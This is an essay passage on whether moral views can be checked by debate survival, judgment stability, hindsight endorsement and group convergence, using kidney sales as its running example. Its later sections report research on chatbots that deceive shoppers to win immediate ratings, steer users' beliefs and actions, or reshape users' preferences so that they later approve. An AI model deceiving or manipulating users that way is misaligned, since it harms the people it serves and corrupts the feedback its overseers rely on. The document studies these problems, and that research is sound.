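Nobody has measured either of these probabilities. The table holds the figure for true views at 0.98 and varies the one for false views. Ratios above 1 favor truth, and the last column assumes a starting credence of 0.5.

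| Chance that a false view survives each challenge | Ratio after two | Ratio after twenty | Credence after twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.19 | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

The bottom row fits the view that convenient falsehoods have better-paid defenders than inconvenient truths. Finding out which row is right would require a list of moral views already marked true or false, as would measuring the reliability of later generations, and this requirement makes the reasoning circular. A person who simply assumes 0.98 and 0.90 has already decided that debate in her society favors moral truth, and is using the arithmetic only to work out how strongly.

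### Changing an answer for no reason

People also change their moral judgments when nobody has challenged them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people, nearly all British, read six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five others, and rated on a seven-point scale whether that person should do it. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed.

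The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning that the participant switched between saying the person should act and saying the person should not. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. More than half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma.

In a third session with 241 of the participants, the people who had reversed were more likely than others to reverse again. Their new answers should have lasted if they had found better reasons during the week. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Sacrificial dilemmas are unusually hard, but Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to general moral questionnaires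 were about as unstable.

These results make the 0.98 and 0.90 in the example look very hard to measure. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, only 86% of judgments went a week without reversing, even though there was no organized challenge. To measure an objection's effect, researchers would therefore need a comparison group that didn't hear it, as Fishkin had in Dallas. Averages over a large group would be steadier than individual answers. But if equal numbers of people switch in each direction, support for a view stays constant even if few of its original supporters still hold it.

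Keswani and colleagues found the same kind of instability when they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past drinking. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and they were less consistent when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other.

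Some participants also relied on fewer of the eight facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been working out what they cared about, or may have been getting tired. Their choices look the same either way. This makes settled opinions harder to trust, because people may settle on a view out of fatigue rather than because they have finished thinking.

### Philosophers at the switch

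Professional philosophers have spent years on questions that most people rarely consider, so their judgments should be steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone pushes a hiker into its path to stop it.

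The order of the two cases made a large difference. Among people who saw the sidetrack case first, 24% rated the two acts equally bad or good, compared with 45% of those who saw the pushing case first. Philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as everyone else. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%, although these include a variant in which the victim falls through a trapdoor.

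Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people in a disaster and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would make these effects smaller. Neither familiarity with the problems nor claimed expertise on them helped. Two fifths of the philosophers said they had a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study. The order of the cases seemed to affect them just as much, although this comparison involved fewer people and might have missed a modest difference. This is a problem for any record of which views survive that relies on people's own reports, because a philosopher can sincerely say she has held her view for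 years even if her answer today depends partly on which case she read first.

The experiment also encouraged half of the participants to reflect. The instructions asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and the website made them wait 15 seconds before they could answer. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the effects were no smaller. This is good evidence that a quick second thought doesn't help, but it is little evidence about a year of reflection. The philosophers' general principles were also more stable than their verdicts. About 60% of them agreed that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, whichever case came first. But an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found that order did influence agreement with this principle,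 so that result is uncertain too.

### Conviction and persuasion

Some views last because of how people hold them. Two psychologists surveyed 1,395 Americans twice, two days to two months apart, about topics such as alcohol, gun control, coffee and same-sex marriage, and asked how far each opinion rested on moral beliefs. Among people who saw their opinion as strongly moral, a one-point difference in the first survey predicted a 0.85-point difference in the second, compared with 0.73 points among people who saw little moral basis for theirs. The pattern varied by topic, but it remained after the psychologists accounted for how certain people were of their opinions.

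This applies to both sides of a dispute. Someone who opposes kidney sales on principle will tend to keep opposing them, and someone who sees the ban as an outrage against liberty will tend to keep supporting them. If one side has more such committed people, its view will survive better for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. A fairer test would follow people who began undecided or switched from the other side.

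People who changed their moral views may simply have met a good persuader. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported an experiment in which a chatbot argued with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. A fact-checker who examined a sample of the chatbot's claims found that most were true. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on chatbots' conversations about British politics with nearly 77,000 people. Between a third and a half of the chatbots' effect on opinion remained after a month, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

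The two experiments used different topics and measures, so they can't show whether honest persuasion lasts longer than dishonest persuasion. They do show that a conversation with a machine can change an opinion for weeks. Someone who knew only that the new opinion had lasted a month couldn't tell whether the persuasion had been honest. If the conversation was about a conspiracy theory, a fact-checker could check the claims in the transcript. But if a chatbot persuades Anna that human organs should never be for sale, a fact-checker can correct its figures on waiting lists without being able to determine whether its moral premises are right.

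### Groups that never met

If a moral view lasts within one group, that may be evidence about the group more than about the view. Agreement between groups that had no influence on each other would be stronger evidence for the view. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that a correct view exists. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) are less hopeful in *Convergence and Compromise*, a paper for Forethought. They conclude that, even in reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

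The value of agreement depends heavily on independence. Suppose five groups each spend a year on the kidney question, and each has a 0.6 chance of reaching the correct verdict, which is another figure that nobody can measure. A single group's verdict favors the truth of its conclusion by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If five independent groups all reach the same verdict, the ratio is

0.6⁵ / 0.4⁵ = 0.0778 / 0.0102 ≈ 7.6.

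Now suppose there is a 50% chance that some common influence, such as a shared religion, makes all five reach whatever verdict one of them would have reached alone. The ratio becomes

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.0778) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.0102) ≈ 1.65.

An even chance of a common influence has removed nearly all the advantage of having five groups instead of one.

Groups that deliberate separately aren't necessarily independent. If they all read the same briefing papers or ask the same chatbot, an error in that source can reach every group. Even groups that have never heard of each other may go wrong for the same reason. Ancient Greeks, ancient Chinese and Aztecs all accepted slavery, though the Aztecs had no contact with the other two. In each society, the people who profited from slavery also had a great deal of power.

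Agreement therefore deserves more trust when the groups have opposite interests. One group might live in a rich country with a long waiting list for kidneys, and another in a district where debtors already sell theirs illegally. If both reached the same conclusion about whether a legal market was acceptable, self-interest would be a poor explanation for at least one group's view.

Organizers can also create some independence between panels. They could assemble twenty panels and randomly vary the moderators, the briefing papers and the order of the witnesses. If the verdicts depended on these choices, no panel's verdict would deserve trust just because its members stuck to it for years afterward. Even if they didn't, the panels could still share a human bias. If people in general care too little about strangers, all twenty panels could reach the same wrong verdict about kidney sellers they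 will never meet.

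## What does it show when people endorse a conclusion in hindsight?

Panels may care too little about kidney sellers they will never meet, but researchers can ask the sellers, years after the operation, whether they are glad they sold a kidney. Psychiatrists have appealed to this kind of hindsight for half a century to justify treating people who refused treatment.

### The thank-you theory

In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone set out the "thank you" theory of involuntary hospitalization. In this theory, doctors overrule the refusal of a patient who is too ill to see that she needs treatment, and she thanks them once she has recovered. Stone wanted doctors to overrule a refusal only if the illness was serious, a treatment existed and a reasonable person would accept it. The patient's thanks would then confirm that the doctors had been right.

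Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested whether patients change their minds. They asked 433 people, within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, whether they needed to be there. About a third had not come voluntarily. A few weeks after the patients went home, when the law no longer required any of them to accept treatment, the researchers asked whether they had needed the hospital.

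Of the 64 patients who had first said they didn't need the hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed it changed their minds. But the theory is mainly about involuntary patients, and they changed their minds less often. Of those who had denied needing the hospital, 61% still denied it.

Many patients concluded that they had needed the hospital but felt no better about how they got there. Improved mood is a poor explanation for this change of mind. People who feel better may speak more kindly about everything, but when the researchers repeated their questions about how much coercion patients had felt and how fairly staff had treated them, the answers hardly changed. Patients also expressed little gratitude. Perhaps some had been unsure from the start and could admit it once nobody was pressing them.

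The researchers couldn't reinterview 38% of the patients, most of whom they couldn't find. These patients resembled the others in age, diagnosis and first opinion, so roughly 40 of them had probably denied needing the hospital. The share of deniers who changed their minds would be 32% instead of 52% if none of those 40 did, and 70% if all of them did.

Later studies have found a similar split. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 63% of the 1,353 patients interviewed after three months in ten European countries approved of their admission. A third of the original patients had dropped out, and some of those interviewed were still in the hospital. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (58%, compared with 65% of the others). Stefan Priebe and colleagues reported in 2009 that, a year after admission,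 40% of involuntary patients in England considered it justified. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites an earlier review in which the share of patients who called their admission justified or their treatment beneficial ranged from 33% to 81%.

Some of the approval is specific and convincing. *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* quotes a patient who was glad of an order that made him take "the tablets when I did not want to and needed to". Other patients asked doctors to place them under supervision because it had helped before. These requests are better evidence than thanks, because the patients were choosing the treatment again and would have to live with it.

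Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who thought that later approval from a "reasonable number" of patients could show that doctors were right not to give the earlier refusals too much weight. It wouldn't change the fact that the doctors had coerced them. Whether 52% is enough to justify the policy depends on how bad it is to lock up someone who never comes to agree, which is a moral question that can't be answered from the interviews.

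If a doctor treated gratitude as a sign of recovery and continued objection as a symptom, no patient's verdict could count against the decision to hospitalize them. Gardner and colleagues avoid this mistake, noting that some of the patients who said they didn't need the hospital may have been right.

### What 305 sellers said

Nobody forces people to sell a kidney the way a hospital forces a patient, though debt may come close. In February 2001, Goyal and colleagues surveyed 305 people who had sold a kidney in Chennai (*Economic and health consequences of selling a kidney in India*, 2002). Nearly all had sold to pay off debts. *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Suceed*, a summary of the survey, reports that brokers and clinics had promised them an average of $1,410 and paid them an average of $1,070.

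About three quarters of the sellers were still in debt. Their average family income had fallen by a third, and 86% said their health was worse. When asked for advice, 79% said they would not recommend selling a kidney.

This is strong evidence that the trade in Chennai was a bad bargain for the sellers. Like the other surveys of illegal sellers, it is weaker evidence about a legal market with full payment and guaranteed aftercare. The survey question also doesn't quite measure regret, because a woman could urge her neighbors not to sell and still think that selling was her own best option when a moneylender was demanding repayment.

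Goyal told VOA that relatives were often present at the interviews, so women whose families had pressured them to sell a kidney may have been reluctant to admit it. The researchers also didn't survey similar debtors who had kept both kidneys, so nobody knows how many of them wished they had sold one.

### The grandson who wouldn't exist

Suppose one of the 21% spent the money on her daughter's wedding and now has a grandson. Without the sale, there would have been no wedding and no grandson. She is very glad she sold her kidney, and it would be strange to tell her she was wrong to feel that way. But her gladness is very weak evidence about whether the sale was a good idea.

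Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that people can reasonably be glad later about a choice they shouldn't have made. She starts with an everyday inference that seems sensible. If I work on my paper tonight instead of going to a movie, I'll be glad tomorrow, so I should work on it. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and won't wish him away, and her later gladness will be reasonable. But she would be mistaken to infer from this that she should conceive now.

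Her reasoning depends on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If I know that tomorrow, with better information, I will reasonably believe a bridge is unsafe, I should already doubt that it is safe, because the bridge won't have changed.

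The mother's preferences at fourteen and thirty differ because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. At thirty she loves a particular boy, which gives her a reason to want him to exist. She didn't have that reason at fourteen, when she had plenty of reasons to wait before having a child. Her preference can reasonably change even if she learns nothing new in between.

Harman's more controversial case concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant, a device that would let their deaf baby hear. They can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes, to value the character that deafness gives him, and to be glad they refused. Harman thinks their gladness would be reasonable, but that they should have chosen the implant because hearing would have been better for him. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees that the parents can't infer from their future gladness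 that they should refuse, but doubts that deafness is worse. Harman relies on a judgment about which life is better to decide whether the parents' hindsight is misleading, but many people hoped to use hindsight to make that very judgment.

In his 2013 book *The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that if we are wholeheartedly glad of something, we can't consistently wish away what made it possible, even if that was terrible. For example, people who love their work at an old university may owe that work to money from the slave trade. On Wallace's view, their attachment to their lives gives them a reason not to regret, all things considered, the history those lives depend on, though they can still say that the slave trade was wrong.

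Being glad of a decision is therefore different from judging it right. The mother may think she should have waited and still be glad she didn't. Many of Gardner's patients judged that they had needed the hospital but weren't grateful for it. A researcher who wants to know what sellers have concluded should ask both whether they are glad they sold and whether they think it was the right decision.

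Harman still thinks being glad afterward is usually a good sign. Working on the paper makes her glad because it makes things better, which is also why she should do it. Her reasons to discount such gladness include misleading evidence, love for someone the decision brought into one's life, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. We can often tell whether these reasons apply without settling the moral question. For example, the grandmother's love for her grandson is obvious whatever one thinks of kidney sales. But Harman also discounts gladness that is unreasonable, and Anna and Ben would disagree about when a seller's gladness is unreasonable.

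### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul describes a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you can choose to become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. They may be right, but becoming a vampire has changed what they enjoy as well as what they know, and you can't separate the two effects by imagining the change. Paul thinks some real choices are like this, especially having a first child. The experience teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way, and it also changes the person who will judge whether it was worth having.

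The best argument for paying attention to hindsight is that people who have lived with an outcome know things about it that others don't. Someone who has never been on dialysis can read that it is exhausting, but a patient knows how exhausting it is. Someone who has sold a kidney knows whether she thinks about the scar every day or forgets it for months, and whether her neighbors treat her differently. If such facts bear on whether a market degrades the people who use it, a voter who ignores the sellers is missing evidence that calm reflection can't supply.

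A person who hasn't had an experience can still use other people's reports of it. Howard thinks hearing parents can predict how their deaf child will feel about an implant by listening to people whose lives resemble the one he would have, even if the parents can't imagine what that life would be like. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise argues that a woman can choose rationally about motherhood by relying on testimony about its value. But she discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will think about how glad they are that their children exist.

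It helps to ask witnesses about particulars. A woman who became a mother at fourteen can accurately report how many classes she missed and how lonely she was, even if she can't wish that her son had never been born. A seller can also accurately describe her pain, her debts and how the clinic treated her. Asking for an overall verdict makes the answer depend more on how the experience has changed the witness.

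### Defending an answer you never gave

Attachment and new tastes develop over years, but people can come to endorse a moral position in minutes because they think it is theirs. In 2012 Lars Hall and two colleagues in Sweden asked 160 people how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was rigged so that when participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving statements with the opposite meaning beside the participants' own marks.

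The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Two answers now meant the reverse of what participants had intended, but 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes, an effect called choice blindness. Many argued fluently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

Hall's participants had no child to love and hadn't lived with any consequences, but believing that a position was their own was often enough for them to find reasons for it. A seller who explains why her decision was right may be doing the same. A fluent, sincere defense of a past decision is therefore weak evidence that the person reached it for those reasons, or would reach it again. The experiment doesn't show that nobody has settled moral opinions, since people noticed many of the changes.

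It is also a reason to record opinions at the time. If Gardner and colleagues had relied on patients to remember what they thought at admission, some might have said they had agreed all along.

### Glad either way

The fourteen-year-old can expect to be glad if she has a baby now. She can also expect to be glad if she waits, because she will then love a different child and won't wish he had never been born either. So the same inference supports both conceiving now and waiting. Someone who wants to learn from hindsight has to consider what people would say after each option.

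The table applies this to people willing to sell a kidney, using invented figures. Some sell one and others keep both, and ten years later the people in each group say whether they are glad they did.

| Pattern | Sellers glad they sold | Others glad they didn't sell | Which option hindsight favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad either way | 90% | 90% | Neither |
| Selling looks better | 90% | 30% | Selling |
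| Keeping looks better | 30% | 90% | Keeping |
| Sorry either way | 30% | 30% | Neither |

Someone who surveys only the sellers can't tell the top two rows apart. If 90% of sellers later endorse selling and 90% of keepers later endorse keeping, the 90% reflects how people adjust to what happened to them. That figure is equally likely whether selling or keeping is better, so it shouldn't change anyone's credence about which is. In the Chennai survey, most sellers advised others against selling. This fits both of the bottom two rows, because debtors who kept their kidneys may have been just as unhappy with their choice.

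Howard turns this comparison into a rule for people who decide on someone else's behalf. Parents, for example, should be able to predict both that their child will reasonably be glad of what they did and that he would reasonably have regretted the alternative. She gives the story of an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. If the father had left the boy's legs alone, the boy would presumably have been glad of that too.

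For the clown, though, Howard thinks hindsight can favor one option. A boy with broken legs has fewer lives open to him, and people with few options often persuade themselves that they like what they have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The boy with healthy legs would have no need to do this, so his gladness is more trustworthy. Ben had the same suspicion about the poor seller who said she would do it again. That suspicion is a fair reason to discount her contentment, but we have to decide which options a person ought to have before we call her preferences adaptive. Howard argues that the parents of a deaf child can reasonably deny that deafness narrows his life in the relevant way, and many people would disagree with her.

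In the implant case, Howard expects the child to be reasonably glad whichever choice his parents make. His parents therefore have to keep deliberating on other grounds, and she doesn't conclude that both choices are fine. Comparing how glad people would be doesn't help much either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely manage and knows she shouldn't have a fifth child. If she had one, she would be passionately glad of it, but if she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been sensible.

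### Whom else to ask

An untreated group would fill in the table's missing column. Doctors can't choose at random which dangerously ill patients to detain, but they could later ask people who were nearly detained whether they wish they had been. In a trial of a legal kidney market, a lottery could choose the sellers if more people volunteered than the clinics needed. The losers would be similar people who had wanted to sell and couldn't. If most winners regretted selling and most losers were relieved that they hadn't, attachment to one's own past would be a poor explanation of their answers, because the winners would be rejecting what they had done.

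People can also be asked beforehand. A patient who is well could say whether she wants doctors to overrule her if she refuses treatment during another episode. If she says yes, refuses while she is ill and approves again afterward, her approval no longer depends on what the treatment did to her. Doctors may not get the chance to ask before a first episode, and a debtor can't say in advance what she will make of an experience she has never had.

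People can also judge the decision as outsiders. In *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, asking whether their hospitalization had been justified and how they would react to another person in the condition described in their own medical charts. A patient who would want help for that person has made a judgment that doesn't depend on defending or resenting her own history. Asking sellers what they would advise others similarly has them judge as outsiders, so the 79% in Chennai is more informative than answers about their own regrets would have been.

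Even a clear result covers only the people who were asked. Howard points out that a guest of honor's delight at a surprise party doesn't settle whether holding the party was right, since his husband may have spent all day cooking. A kidney buyer who is alive because of the operation will nearly always be glad of it, but the seller may not be. Asking them both afterward can accurately establish what each thinks, but someone still has to weigh their verdicts against each other.

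### A television without 8K

Companies that train chatbots have a practical interest in when people rate the answers. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model produce more of what they rated highly. Raters normally judge an answer right away, so a shopper may give the highest rating to a chatbot that talked her into buying the wrong television.

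In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until a language model had simulated what the customer would do after the conversation and how it would turn out. A chatbot might get a better immediate rating by promising that a television has 8K resolution, but in the simulation the customer takes it home and finds that it doesn't. Because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is imperfect. Liang and colleagues also used a language model as the judge during training, then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people.

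Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about three products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy one. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Afterward, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

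| Chatbot trained on | Rating at the time | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the time, but they saw a large difference in hindsight, and their hindsight ratings agreed with the objective measure. This is the clearest success for hindsight in any of these studies. It worked because the researchers had fixed what each shopper needed. Learning after the purchase that the television lacked 8K gave shoppers more information without changing their needs.

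A simulation of a kidney seller ten years from now would have to predict both what will have happened to her and what she will care about by then. If the model that writes the simulation assumes that people come to accept having sold a kidney, the simulated seller will approve, and her rating will reflect that assumption. The experiment also gave no new information to shoppers who bought nothing, so it had no hindsight judgments from people who passed up a product they would have liked.

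Real conversations with chatbots show a similar gap between approval and regret. In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations, looking for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgments for them or steering them into actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases were rare, but users rated conversations with these signs more favorably than others. When users had apparently acted on Claude's judgments, for example by sending a message it had written for them, their ratings fell below the average, and some said they regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate the conversations highly, while still holding those beliefs.

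### Which Bob to please

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and scores each showing −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing +100 and wants the system to continue. The total score for three showings depends on whether it is calculated using Bob's original preferences or his new ones.

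| Whose scores count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The bottom row is hindsight endorsement. A system that aims for it does best by changing Bob as early as possible, because the later Bob will approve even of the showing the earlier Bob hated. Carroll and colleagues say that aiming for hindsight endorsement gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, and they think ordinary RLHF comes close to this standard, since raters judge a response after it has affected them.

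Letting the first Bob decide also causes problems. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to keep him one, and change him back if he ever gave up those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count. One uses the preferences Bob would have developed if the system had never existed. This stops the system from counting approval it produced by changing him, but it also ignores any preferences he forms because of what the system helps him learn. All eight rules either allow influence that seems objectionable or risk making the system too cautious to be useful.

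We also can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The system might be a tutor, and Bob a boy who hates math until he starts to understand it. Nearly everyone would side with the later Bob about math and the earlier Bob about conspiracy theories, because they already have a view about which change is an improvement.

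One of the eight rules is meant to avoid taking sides between versions of Bob. It lets the system act only if every version it could bring about, including the present one, would rate the result at least as good as having no system. Some policies on kidneys might pass a similar test. Free medical care for people who have already sold one would probably suit a debtor who is considering a sale, both now and later, whether or not she sells. But the rule often permits only inaction. It would rule out math tutoring for Bob as well as exposure to conspiracy theories.

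## Is the circularity fatal, and can the substitutes be tested?

All four substitutes rely on moral judgment somewhere. People who want to check a moral claim have to choose the judges, and they tend to choose ones who already agree with them. If they use an idealized judge, they have to decide which conditions are ideal, such as calmness or equal concern for everyone. If they let a poll, an evaluator or a reference trader settle the question, they are checking one set of moral opinions against another. The method may also shape the people who later judge the claim, as when the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

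Bob was only one person, but a published forecast or a popular chatbot could influence most of the people whose later opinions we hoped to use as a check.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

Suppose a third of the people alive in 2076 will condemn kidney sales whatever they hear, and another third will accept them whatever they hear. The rest will adopt whichever view they expect the majority to hold. If a respected institute forecasts that 67% will condemn kidney sales, the last third will condemn them too, and the forecast will come true. A forecast of 33% would also come true, because the last third would then accept the sales. The institute is right either way, so its accuracy record can't reveal that its forecast determined the outcome.

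Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast even if the forecast changes votes, as long as she allows for that effect. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three other computer scientists developed a general theory of such forecasts, which they called performative prediction. They call a forecasting model stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model on the latest data produces the same model again, so the people running it never find a reason to change it. Both of the institute's forecasts are stable in this sense.

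The example exaggerates the effect. In experiments, people who see poll results before giving their own opinion usually move only modestly toward the majority. The institute could also measure its influence by publishing the forecast in some randomly chosen countries and sealing it until 2076 in the others. But people in the other countries could learn nothing from it until then.

### A chatbot that repeats its users

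*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between language models and their users. Companies train a model on what people write and prefer, the model's answers influence people, and the companies train the next version on what those people write. The hypothesis is that this can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief that later evidence hardly shifts.

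In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking her own noisy measurements and consults an AI that combines everybody's estimates. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it includes her earlier estimate, so she counts her own opinion twice. Her inflated confidence then feeds into the answers the AI gives everyone else.

Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means full trust. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence in circulation by

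(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this figure is above 1, the influence of old estimates grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements dominate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will then certainly settle on a wrong value. If the figure is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

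The proof shows only that the group's final value won't be exactly right, so it may still be close. People also tend to give each member of a large group less weight, and some people check facts, both of which work against lock-in. But in the model, only people's own measurements pull them toward the truth. Someone thinking about kidney sales can look up waiting lists and sellers' health, but she can't measure how wrong a sale is. If the loop operates at all, moral opinion has less to correct it than factual opinion does.

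Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from an online debate forum. The same model played an authority that summarized these opinions and reported them back. On all four, opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence.

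Evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across 837,989 ChatGPT conversations from a period of about a year. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster after each of three switches to a newer model version, though one of these results depended on the choice of measure. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

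They call these results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure also covers only which subjects people bring up, not what they think about them, so a public that has come to agree about abortion could get the same score as one that argues about it constantly.

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to find out more, because they could randomly vary what their users see. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is hard to say how much a 2076 poll on kidney sales would reflect people's own thinking and how much the answers chatbots had given them.

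### Checking eyes with eyes

People have to use moral judgment to check moral judgment, and the same is true of other faculties. The best-known example in the theory of knowledge is eyesight. *Circularity*, a chapter meant as therapy for readers who fear circular reasoning, argues that many circles are harmless and that some are essential to a theory.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines that you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and I want to know whether you are right. I can look for myself, or set up a camera or a machine that analyzes its pictures, but eventually somebody has to look at something. If we check a long list of sightings this way and find that 97% were correct, we have used perception to show that perception is reliable. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability depends on the source itself. He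 thinks memory and reasoning are probably basic too.

The list of sightings differs from the simplest kind of circular argument, in which the conclusion is one of the premises, because "perception is reliable" appears nowhere on the list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston reached the surprising view that such a list can justify the conclusion. If perception is in fact reliable, we are justified in believing each item, and we can reason from the items to the conclusion. But he admitted that the same is true of crystal balls. If gazing into one is reliable, a gazer can use its track record to show that it is. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust her eyes or the ball.

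The philosopher Jonathan Vogel objects that reasoning of this kind makes knowledge too easy to get. His character Roxanne believes whatever her car's gas gauge reads and never checks the tank. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she notes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Vogel thinks she has learned nothing about the gauge, even if it is accurate. Stewart Cohen extends the objection to every theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. But if we must first know that a source is reliable, then, as the ancient skeptics noticed, we need a second source to show that it is, a third to show that the second is, and so on.

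One clear fault in Roxanne's method is that a broken gauge would have earned the same perfect record. Some uses of the substitutes share this fault, as when a doctor treats patients' complaints as symptoms or Ben counts later opinion only when it agrees with him. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts such cases with a better one. Believing that a witness is reliable just because he says so is dogmatic, but a critical listener can judge his reliability from a large amount of his testimony. The listener still relies on the witness's own words, but contradictions among them could count against him.

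Michael Bergmann thinks circularity is harmful only when someone doubts the source. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he holds that a circular argument can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but that people rarely have such doubts. The circularity is harmless for someone who trusts her eyes and has no reason not to, but harmful for someone who already suspects that her eyes are unreliable.

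People who look for a check on morality usually have doubts, though often limited ones. Anna and Ben distrust each other's judgment about kidney sales, so neither can settle the question with a panel chosen for its views on organs. But neither doubts that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If they choose a panel using only moral judgments they both accept, their check is still circular, but it doesn't rely on the judgment they are arguing about. This won't satisfy a person who doubts all moral judgment, just as no list of goldfinches will satisfy a person who doubts all perception.

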